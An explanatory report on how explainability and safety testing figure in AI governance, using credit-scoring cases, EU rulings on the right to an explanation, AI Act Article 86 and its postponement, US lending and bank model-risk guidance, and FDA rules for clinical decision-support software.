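# Explainability and safety testing in the governance of AI systems

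## What it means to explain an AI system and what it means to test one

Explainability is the extent to which someone can give a person the reasons for an AI model's output. Regulators of finance, medicine and transport ask for it, as do the companies that build the most capable AI systems, often citing safety. In safety testing, a tester runs the system under chosen conditions and measures what it does. A lender may be able to explain every decision of a credit model that treats people badly, and a hospital may have good reason to rely on a diagnostic model that nobody can explain. Whether demanding explanations makes anyone safer therefore depends on what an explanation establishes and whether it can ever replace a test.

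### Why nobody can read a large model

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. If a lender's program refuses every applicant whose debts exceed half their income, an auditor can find the line of code that makes that comparison. The developers of a machine-learning model instead choose a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure gradually changes those numbers until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes a rule about debt, and how the model treats debt depends on many parameters acting together, most of which also help compute everything else.

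A linear regression with few parameters multiplies each input by one number and adds up the results, so anyone who looks at the numbers can see what another thousand euros of debt does to a credit score. A deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of such sums, with a non-linear step after each layer, so the effect of the extra debt depends on all the other inputs at once. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) concludes that nobody can conclusively attribute such a network's output to particular combinations of inputs. The paper comes from the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors. To illustrate the scale of these networks, it cites GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters. Reading them all at one per second would take about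 5,500 years. Language models also draw each next word partly at random from the most likely candidates, so the same question can produce different answers.

Access to a model's numbers is not enough to explain its output. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that anyone who runs a neural network can print all its parameters and every intermediate value it computes for a given input. The printout would be a complete and true account of how the network produced its output, but for all but the most trivial problems it would be useless because no one could understand it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes two meanings of "black box": a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, and a function that its owner keeps secret. Disclosing a function ends the secrecy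 but does not make the function any less complicated.

### Explainability and interpretability

Explainability is closely related to interpretability, which is the extent to which a person can understand the inner workings of a model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues associate explainability with why a model produced a result, such as why it recommended accepting a credit application, and interpretability with how it did so, such as how it determined that an insurer should not cover a property.

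The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reverses these definitions. In its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), explainability concerns how a system made a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the output means to its user. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the conflict in a footnote. Other writers do not distinguish between the two terms. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), a much-cited early paper, uses "interpretability" for any way of explaining a system to people or presenting it in terms they can understand, which covers both meanings.

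The FSI paper and NIST's framework describe much the same two things but label them differently, which matters because the labels end up in contracts and rulebooks. Suppose a bank's contract requires an "interpretable" credit model. Under the FSI definition, the vendor has to supply a model whose workings a person can follow. Under NIST's, a clear description of why the model refused a particular applicant may be enough, and a vendor can often produce one even for a model whose workings nobody can follow. NIST is revising its framework, so its wording may change. From here on, this report uses both words in the FSI sense.

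Both are also matters of degree. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable will often have to settle for "yes, to a certain extent", and that the threshold will depend on the context and on who is asking.

### Readable models and explanations after the fact

One way to obtain reasons is to build a model that people can read. A decision tree, for example, is a branching series of if-then questions, so a person can follow an applicant's path through it to the result. Rudin describes a model with three rules that uses only a person's age and number of past crimes to predict whether police will arrest them again after release. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions and that needs more than 130 factors. Rudin argues from cases like this that complicated models often have no real advantage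 in accuracy when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised variables, as much of a lender's data do. The argument is harder to extend to images. Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains there and that interpretability is more difficult to define.

The other way is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output, because people cannot read the model directly. Often the method fits a second, simpler model to the behaviour of the first. The explanation may estimate how much each input contributed to the output (a feature attribution), or it may identify a change to the inputs that would have changed the output (a counterfactual explanation). Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote a counterfactual explanation in which an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have offered the loan if that income had been £45,000.

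The models that people can read are therefore only some of the models that can be explained. Rudin argues that any post-hoc explanation worth having alongside a black box must differ from it somewhere. If the explanation matched the original model everywhere, it would be an equivalent model that people could read, and the lender could discard the original. An inexact explanation can still be useful. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) treats simplification as a normal feature of explanations, which have to be both accurate to the model and comprehensible to people. These two aims conflict sharply for very large models, and how well existing methods meet both is an empirical question.

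Sheh and Monteath compare explaining a decision to fitting a curve. Infinitely many curves pass through a single point, and infinitely many explanations fit a single decision, though only one matches the process that produced it. They call an explanation drawn from that process "introspective" and one from outside it a "post-hoc rationalisation", and they warn that the person who receives the explanation may be unable to tell which kind it is. The user of a service robot that takes a long way round a building may want only a plausible explanation, but an engineer who has to correct a fault, or an investigator who has to assign responsibility, needs the actual cause.

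Explanations also differ in how much of a model they cover. A local explanation concerns one decision, such as why the model rejected a particular loan application, while a global explanation describes the model's general patterns. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that people need local explanations to justify a specific decision and global ones to detect bias. For example, a refused loan applicant may learn from an accurate local explanation that her short credit history counted against her, but not that the model marks down everyone in her district. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, customers mostly want local explanations, while developers, validators and regulators are more concerned with global ones. Lenders' legal duties to each group differ accordingly.

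### Tests, assurance and safety cases

A safety test runs a system under chosen conditions and measures whether its behaviour causes or risks harm. It needs no access to the model's inner workings. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a proposed standard on AI testing requires that a test follow a specified, repeatable procedure and determine something measurable, such as how many inputs from a given dataset receive the right answer. NIST treats testing as one of several evaluation methods and distinguishes two aims of evaluation, verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. A credit model built to a specification for mortgages could pass verification but fail validation if the lender uses it for small online purchases.

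The vocabulary of testing is not settled either. In August 2026, NIST was still inviting comment on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation, with its draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

NIST's 2023 framework borrows its definition of safety from an international standard, under which a system should not, "under defined conditions", endanger human life, health, property or the environment. Test results are limited in the same way, because they apply only to the conditions that the tester chose. NIST also expects results for AI systems to show tendencies or likelihoods more often than certainties. In lending, the harms are mostly unfair refusals and loans that people cannot afford. NIST would class some of these as fairness problems rather than safety problems, but testers measure them in much the same way.

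Assurance is justified confidence that a system meets a stated requirement in its conditions of use, and it takes more than a test result. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international standard for the vocabulary of assurance, ties assurance to a claim. The claim must be true or false, and it must set limits on a defined property, and on the uncertainty about it, for a stated period and under stated conditions. "Our credit model is safe" meets almost none of these requirements. "Of the online loans under €5,000 that the model approves during 2027, fewer than 4% will default, with 95% confidence" would qualify. Test results from 2025 could be evidence for that claim, as could inspections, simulations or audits, but someone still has to argue that the borrowers of 2027 will resemble those of 2025.

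A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have since adopted safety cases, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the term to the training of a model as well as its deployment. Feakins and colleagues criticise the AI versions for relying too heavily on tests at the moment of release. They write that aerospace engineers do test aircraft parts by firing birds at them, but that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the argument.

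### Where an explanation can stand in for a test

An explanation gives the reason for an AI system's output, while a test measures what the system does under given conditions and how often. Neither can be inferred from the other. For example, a lending model may refuse an applicant because of her debts, but that reason does not show how many reliable borrowers the model refuses. Nor would a test finding that 3% of approved borrowers default show why the model refused her.

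Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for explanation arises when the statement of a problem is incomplete. In their view, nobody needs an explanation from aircraft collision avoidance systems, which act without human intervention, because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly and validated the systems in real use. For a complex task, however, no one can list every scenario in which the system might fail, and a notion such as fairness may be too abstract to write down as a measurable target. People then inspect the system's reasons in the hope of recognising a bad one. This is probably the best case for explanation as a safety measure. Unlike testing, explanation works only if the stated reasons are the real ones and the person inspecting them can spot what is wrong.

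### One lender, four models

Suppose a lender is choosing among four credit models. The table sorts them by whether anyone can explain their decisions and whether anyone has tested them.

| | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Explained | A short list of rules with a measured record. A refused applicant can learn the reason, and the lender knows how often approved borrowers default. | A points formula that anyone can read. The reason for each refusal is plain, but nobody has measured whom the formula harms. |
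| Not explained | A neural network with a good measured record. The lender knows how often approved borrowers default and cannot say why the network refused a given person. | A neural network that the lender bought and switched on. The lender has neither reasons nor a record. |

The grid adapts a typology from *Beyond Explainability: The Case for AI Validation* (2025), which classifies systems as explainable or opaque and as valid or non-valid. "Tested" differs slightly from "valid" because it describes what people have found out about a system rather than the system itself. A system that nobody has tested may still work well.

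The Finnish lender Svea Ekonomi relied on a similar points formula in July 2015, when it refused credit to a man in his thirties who wanted to buy building materials online. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, an outside scoring service had awarded him points based on how common poor credit records were in the groups he belonged to. Men received fewer points than women, and native speakers of Finnish fewer than native speakers of Swedish. Age and place of residence also counted. The man had no payment defaults on record, and the lender never looked at his income. He would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In April 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000.

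A person could work out such a score with pencil and paper, but that simplicity did not help the applicant. It did help the investigators, who could see from the formula, without running any statistics, that gender affected the score. A test might have been less useful to them. Men in Finland do default more often than women, as AlgorithmWatch notes, so a tester who measured only how well the scores predicted defaults could have approved the formula. To find the problem, the tester would have had to suspect it beforehand and compare how the formula scored men and women with equally clean records.

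Now suppose the lender has tested the neural network with the good record on 20,000 past loans kept out of its training data. It found fewer defaults among the borrowers the network would have approved than among those its own staff approved, and similar refusal rates for men and women with similar finances. (The figures are invented.) Explanations of single decisions could not have shown this. But the lender had made loans only to applicants it accepted, so the test can't show how those it turned away would have repaid. And when a refused applicant asks why, the lender can offer only whatever explanation a post-hoc method produces.

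Whether a bank should use such a model is disputed. NIST's 2023 framework counts "accurate but opaque and uninterpretable systems" as undesirable. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let banks use complex models with limited explainability where they perform better, given adequate safeguards. They are more concerned about models from third parties. They cite a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the responding firms only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because third parties had supplied the models. Such a firm may be closer to the bottom right of the table than it realises, unless it runs its own tests.

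## Explanations owed to people affected by a decision

In the European Union and the United States, the law often entitles people to an explanation when a lender, an employer or a benefits office turns them down. This right exists so that they can understand the decision, correct false information behind it and contest it, and any effect on the AI system's safety is incidental.

### Why a refused applicant needs reasons

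The argument for the entitlement has four premises:

1. When an organisation makes a decision that seriously affects someone, that person should have a real chance to contest it.
2. She cannot contest it effectively unless she knows its grounds.
3. She can learn the grounds only from the organisation, because all she sees is the refusal.
4. An organisation that hands the decision to a machine still owes her what it would have owed her otherwise.

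If these are true, the organisation owes her the grounds, in a form that she can use.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right to contest some automated decisions. It bars organisations from making decisions with legal or similarly significant effects by automated means alone, unless a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, state their view and contest the decision. BEUC (2026), the umbrella body for European consumer organisations, argues that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions when obscure algorithms make them. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), says in a manual for businesses that people often need an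 explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

The claim that a loan applicant must know why she was refused in order to contest the decision is the easiest to attack, because a lender could offer everyone it refuses a fresh assessment by an employee who never sees the model's score. This may be good enough for simple decisions. But without knowing the grounds for the refusal, she would not know what to bring to the second assessment, such as a payslip, proof that a debt on her file belongs to someone else, or a legal objection to one of the lender's criteria.

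None of the four premises is about mistakes. Even if a credit model always predicted correctly who would default, a refused applicant could object that it used a ground the lender had no right to use. In the Finnish case, the tribunal prohibited the scoring even though men did default more often than women. The applicant could also object that the lender had chosen the wrong thing to predict, such as a single late payment when what matters is whether she eventually repays. And she could not know that the model was always right. Similarly, a criminal court that had never convicted an innocent person would still have to tell the accused the charge and hear her answer.

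Someone who values procedures only for their results will reject the view that fair procedure requires explanations, since explaining the decisions of an infallible model would cost money and improve no outcome. The disagreement matters even though every real model errs, because it affects what could satisfy the duty to explain. If explanations were owed only to catch errors, a lender with an excellent test record might reasonably offer the record instead, but no test record can replace an explanation owed as a matter of fair procedure.

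### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The right to contest is central to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell CK about the logic of the decision. The company had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and it went to court claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her more.

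In 2019 the court found against the company because CK could not tell from the information it had sent her how her score had been calculated. The company gave her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, declined to do so because it considered that the company had done enough. The information CK did have was also puzzling, since it described her credit standing as very good.

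CK then asked Vienna's Administrative Court to enforce the decision, so the court had to determine exactly what the company owed her. It appointed an expert, who proposed that the company disclose at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information. The Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required this much disclosure.

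Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about her. The EU Court of Justice held that this right exists mainly to let people state their view and contest the decision under Article 22, which they cannot fully do without understanding the reasons for it. It concluded that Article 15 contains "a genuine right to an explanation". A company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

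A company does not meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Sheh and Monteath's printout of a neural network's parameters would fail for the same reason. Research from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, cited by the legal blog Data Protection Report, gives some support to the Court's view of what helps people. Participants who received more information about an algorithm's inner workings showed worse judgement on average.

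The Court also ruled that complexity does not excuse a failure to explain. It suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, the Viennese court might accept a counterfactual explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one the company had described to CK, the company would have to explain the difference.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes a slightly broader right than the judgment does. It states that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how it used them, whereas the corresponding passage of the judgment mentions only which data the company used. The difference may not matter much, since it would be hard to describe the principles "actually applied" without explaining how the company used the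 data. The press release does not bind the Court. The ruling binds national courts across the EU that face a similar question, though it left CK's own dispute for the Viennese court to decide.

Under the Court's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a country cannot fix the result in advance. Data Protection Report doubts whether every authority or court has the technical expertise to understand the secrets it would assess.

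Data Protection Report points out that the judgment leaves unclear what a company must provide when even the developers do not fully understand how their model reached a decision. Counterfactual explanations of such a model may be slow and expensive to produce and may still be only approximate, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to explain what the company "actually applied".

The other difficulty is checking whether an explanation is true. The Viennese court had worried that a right to information would be worthless if companies could give false information without anyone noticing. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list. Under Article 15, CK can see the personal data the company holds about her and check whether her address is right, but she can't tell from this whether the company's account of its scoring is true. A data protection authority is better able to find out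 because it can use its GDPR powers to demand all the information it needs.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated decisions, so it may not apply when a loan officer weighs a score against other evidence. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence adopted in 2024, is broader in this respect. Many of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer, the organisation using a system, makes on the basis of output from a high-risk system in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

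Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) give the most detailed reading of Article 86 of the AI Act in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian social affairs ministry. The article covers uses such as credit scoring (but not fraud detection), hiring, school admissions and exams, public benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance. It excludes the safety components of critical infrastructure, even though Annex III lists them along with the covered uses. The European Commission's draft of the Act did not include the article. The European Parliament added it in 2023, after a debate about whether a product safety law should give rights to individuals at all. Wendehorst and Dorffner regard it as the only individual right in the Act, strictly speaking.

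How much Article 86 adds to the GDPR is uncertain. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that Article 22 of the GDPR already applies when an agency computes a score automatically and another company's decision depends heavily on it. Wendehorst and Dorffner think this ruling removed much of the need for a separate right. They infer that Article 86 must still cover somewhat more, including any use of a system's output that could substantially influence the decision. A commentary from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc also expects the article to have limited practical effect, given the GDPR. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. CK would still rely on the GDPR, but an applicant might need Article 86 if a loan officer refused her after weighing the same score against her payslips.

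Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but does not mention the model's logic. A lender might therefore comply even if nobody can explain its neural network, by writing that the network's score counted for about half of the decision and the loan officer's concern about the applicant's debts for the rest. The applicant would then know how the lender decided, but not why the network scored her as it did.

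### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The AI Act originally scheduled Article 86 for 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The postponed rules include those on risk management, transparency to deployers and human oversight.

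Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. Recital 40 of the Omnibus names only the three sections of Chapter III and describes 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, also shows the general date as unchanged except for provisions with their own dates. The law firm A&O Shearman reads the amended Act the same way in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

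Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists these classification rules among those postponed. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, writes more broadly in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the Omnibus postpones the provisions "defining the legal framework for high-risk AI systems". A lender could therefore argue that Article 86 does not apply to any system until December 2027, because no system is legally high-risk before then.

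Wendehorst and Dorffner, writing before the Omnibus, lend this argument some support. They conclude that Article 86 does not apply to a system that the classification rules exclude from the high-risk category because it does not materially influence decisions. An applicant could answer that Article 86 defines the systems it covers by reference to Annex III, which can be read without the classification rules. The literal reading seems stronger, since the legislature specified what it was postponing and did not include Article 86. But a deployer that refuses to explain a decision before December 2027 would have an arguable defence.

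Even if the right applies now, people may find it hard to use. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them, but it is in one of the postponed sections. Until it applies, a loan applicant may have the right to ask about an AI system that the lender has no duty under that article to disclose.

Older systems may be entirely exempt from the duty to explain. Under the Act, high-risk systems already on the market before the rules start never have to comply with them, apart from the outright bans, unless their design changes significantly. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.) While the Omnibus was still a proposal, a Dutch parliamentary committee warned in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de tijdelijke commissie Grondrechten en constitutionele toetsing* (2026) that postponing the rules would exempt more systems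 and give companies a reason to launch early. The final law keeps the exemption. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, a single unit lawfully on the market before the rules start is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. If the exemption extends to Article 86, a bank that buys an existing credit model in 2027 might never owe anyone an explanation under that article.

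### Specific reasons in US lending

US credit law applies whether or not a machine made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a creditor that refuses an application to give specific reasons in an adverse action notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a 2023 announcement that this duty remains even if a black-box model makes the reasons difficult to identify. On that view, a lender cannot lawfully use a model to refuse applicants if it cannot give the reasons for the refusals.

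The reasons must also be the real ones. The CDIA, the US credit-reporting industry's trade association, quotes the official commentary on Regulation B, which requires a creditor to disclose its actual reasons even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to her creditworthiness. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied this to the checklists of reasons in the Bureau's sample forms, which a creditor may use only if the reasons it ticks are specific and are the principal reasons for the refusal. For example, a lender whose model rejected an applicant mainly because of where she shops could not tick "insufficient income" just because it was the nearest entry on the list.

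The CFPB has since withdrawn that circular and its predecessor, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which dealt with credit decisions by complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among dozens of documents withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The circulars were interpretations, so withdrawing them did not amend the Act or Regulation B, and creditors must still give specific reasons. But the withdrawal removed the Bureau's explicit position that a model's complexity is no excuse for failing to do so.

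The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies only to creditors. As the 2023 circular noted, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires employers, landlords, insurers and anyone else who takes adverse action based on information in a consumer report to give notice.

### A true reason from a model that is wrong about a group

Consider a hypothetical lender that refuses applicants when its model estimates their risk of default at more than 10%. The model assigns a 20% risk to everyone with less than two years of credit history in the country. That estimate is correct for people who grew up there, but only 5% of recent immigrants with short histories would default, because their short history reflects when they arrived rather than how they handle money. The lender refuses one of these immigrants and writes to her that her credit history is too short and that it would have accepted her with two years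 of history.

The letter is accurate, and we assume that the length of a credit history is a lawful criterion. The letter gives a specific and principal reason, as US law requires, and includes the kind of counterfactual that the Court of Justice suggested. When the applicant checks her data, she finds no mistake. If she asks for a human review, the reviewer may simply confirm that the model worked as its developers intended, even though 95 out of 100 newcomers like her would have repaid their loans.

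Her letter, a local explanation, cannot show her this. Even a thousand such letters would show only that the lender often gives newcomers this reason, not whether they would have repaid. To find that out, someone has to compare how newcomers and locals with equally short histories repaid loans from this lender or another one.

The explanation is still of some use to her because she now knows the criterion. She can argue that a short credit history means something different in her case, and send the lender her credit record from abroad. A sensible reviewer might then approve the loan. But the next newcomer would receive the same letter unless the lender also treated her complaint as evidence about its model. A consumer organisation that collected many such letters would at least know which criterion to investigate.

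Similar problems occur in hiring. The Dutch committee's letter cites a report by the national data protection authority on employers that use AI to filter CVs by keyword. The choice of keywords can exclude equally suitable candidates from some groups more often. An employer could still truthfully tell each rejected candidate which keyword was missing.

The Digital Omnibus makes it easier to look for such patterns by letting providers and deployers of any AI system process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But the new provision does not require them to do so, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. The AI Act does require providers of high-risk systems to look for and correct bias, but that duty has been postponed to December 2027. Until then, a European lender that automatically refuses the newcomer owes her a reason under the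 GDPR, but the AI Act does not require the model's provider to check whether that reason holds for people like her.

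## Explanations for those who supervise and operate AI systems

The newcomer with the short credit history cannot see that the lender's model is wrong about people like her. The lender's risk staff or a banking supervisor could find out, because they can examine the model, its data and the repayment records. Regulators also want explanations for people in these positions, and for the loan officers, doctors and pilots who use a model's output in their work. They need explanations to control the model rather than to contest a decision, so they must understand it well enough to approve it, correct it, overrule it or switch it off.

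### Why control might require understanding

Suppose that 2,000 of the lender's 100,000 past borrowers were recent immigrants. The model could be wrong about many of them and still get excellent results in a test on all 100,000, because they make up only 2% of the total. An employee who validates the model might find these mistakes if she learned that it relies heavily on the length of a credit history. She could then think of immigrants, who may have short histories for reasons unrelated to money, and look up how they had repaid. The explanation would help her choose which borrowers to check, but she would still need to check them, since the immigrants might have repaid as badly as the model predicted.

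An explanation can also reveal a fault in a model before outcome data does. Mortgages default over many years, so a bank may have made thousands of bad loans by the time repayment records show the problem. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a similar concern from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which warned that insurers might underprice risks without noticing if they cannot explain their models. They also cite FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which objects that nobody can critically assess results that cannot be understood, explained or reproduced. They conclude that a supervisor is unlikely to trust a model whose results make no sense to her.

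Distrust of models that their users don't understand is older than modern AI. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, was preparing to let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. It warned that estimates of default would not inspire confidence if they came from a "black box" that the bank's staff did not understand well.

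But a supervisor who rejects every model she cannot understand will reject some good ones. Banks may use their credit models to calculate capital only if the results are "plausible and intuitive". Two Dutch financial regulators, also cited in the FSI paper, note that AI sometimes produces counterintuitive results that are better estimates than those of traditional models. The case for requiring understanding is probably strongest where outcomes are rare or slow to appear. It is weaker for a model that detects card fraud, because its mistakes come to light within weeks.

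### What US banking regulators expect

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which replaced guidance from 2011 (SR 11-7). It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Under SR 26-2, model validation includes an assessment of "conceptual soundness" and an "outcomes analysis". Conceptual soundness covers the developers' assumptions, their choice of data and the tests they ran while building the model. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. To assess a credit model's conceptual soundness, a validator might ask why the developers treated a short credit history as a sign of risk, and whether their data included immigrants. For the outcomes analysis, she would compare predicted defaults with actual ones. If the model predicted that 4% of borrowers would default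 and 7% did, something is wrong, even if the reasons for each score look sensible.

Theory can help a validator judge a simple model's design. For example, more debt should make default more likely, and she can check whether a linear regression shows this. No such theory exists for the parameters of a neural network. The agencies accept this, and suggest that "interpretability measures" or benchmarking against other models may be more practical in some cases. They do not define interpretability measures. Feature attributions are the obvious candidates, although researchers dispute how faithfully they reflect a model's workings. Benchmarking means giving two models the same applicants and comparing the results, which does not explain why either model produced them. A bank could therefore follow this part of the guidance without explaining any of its neural network's outputs.

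The agencies also recommend "effective challenge", in which experts criticise a model and have the independence and standing to get it changed. An expert who cannot follow how a model works can still challenge its results, but will find it harder to challenge its assumptions before the results come in. Tests can also correct the experts. Where a model's design depends heavily on expert judgement, the agencies advise banks to evaluate that judgement using outcomes analysis.

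SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies describe both as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to decide on suitable controls. A bank that uses a language model to summarise loan files therefore gets no specific advice from the guidance on validating the model, though the model is much harder to explain than a credit-scoring regression. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A rule that refuses everyone whose debts exceed half their income could fall outside the guidance, even if nobody had measured whom the rule harms.

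The agencies also cannot enforce the guidance, and they state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. They would not criticise a bank merely for skipping outcomes analysis, but they might act if the omission led to reckless lending.

Models from outside suppliers are a particular problem because a supplier may refuse to reveal its code, data or methods. The US agencies still advise banks to learn about the design and conceptual soundness of such a model and monitor its results. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that Japan's regulator accepts that a bank may have to validate a supplier's model with the best information available, whereas under the standards of the United Arab Emirates' central bank, a model that the bank does not fully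 understand is not fit for purpose.

### A proposal to admit opaque models

In their FSI paper, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines on model risk from five countries, including SR 11-7. Few mentioned explainability, but many implicitly required it, for example by expecting directors to understand their bank's models and validators to assess the underlying logic. The guidelines also require stricter controls for riskier models and treat complexity as a source of risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it.

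The paper's proposed solution starts with a burden of proof. A bank that prefers a complex model to a simple one could have to justify the choice by showing how much better the complex model performs across a range of scenarios. If it performed "unambiguously and significantly better", the supervisor could let the bank use it even though it fell somewhat short of the usual standard of explainability. The bank would have to accept safeguards in return:

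- Stability tests check whether the model's outputs remain consistent when the bank repeats a run or varies the conditions.
- Continuous monitoring looks for changes in the outputs once the model is in use.
- Circuit breakers stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected situations. A lender might set one to trip if the approval rate doubled overnight.
- For the most consequential uses, the bank would have to be ready to withdraw the model as soon as it found a relevant flaw.

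Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that calculate a bank's required capital. A model that underestimates risk lets the bank hold too little capital, and the bank profits from the error until losses occur. They suggest allowing complex AI models only for certain kinds of risk, or applying a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. The requirement depends on the bank's total risk-weighted assets. Under Basel III, the current international standard, the bank's models cannot bring that total below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. A higher floor for AI models would reduce the damage from an error without anyone having to understand the model.

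These safeguards work better against some failures than others. The model that misjudges newcomers would pass a stability test because it rejects them consistently. A circuit breaker would not trip, since nothing unusual happens on any given day, and an output floor would not help the people a bank turns away, because it protects depositors. Comparing repayments by group would expose the fault, but the proposal does not specifically call for this. The proposal is more convincing for capital calculations, where the main danger is one large loss, which a floor directly limits.

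The exemption would also apply only where the gap in explainability is limited, so it would do little for large language models. Some experts doubt that the gain in performance is common. The FSI paper cites a report by Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, which found, as Rudin did, that complex models do not always predict better than interpretable ones.

### Medical software that doctors can check

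In the United States, a good enough explanation can exempt a medical product from regulatory review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much of the software that helps with diagnosis and treatment, and many manufacturers need its clearance or approval before selling a device. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device.

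Software must meet four criteria to be exempt from regulation. It must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart monitor trace. It must work with medical information about a patient or with sources such as clinical guidelines. It must support the decisions of a health professional, not a patient. It must enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

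The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation, which does not bind manufacturers. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, reproduces the version of 29 January, which corrected one from earlier that month. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers tell doctors what information the software uses and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. It also recommends telling doctors what data the developers relied on, what clinical studies found, and whether any of the patient's data is missing. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and even if its workings are a trade secret.

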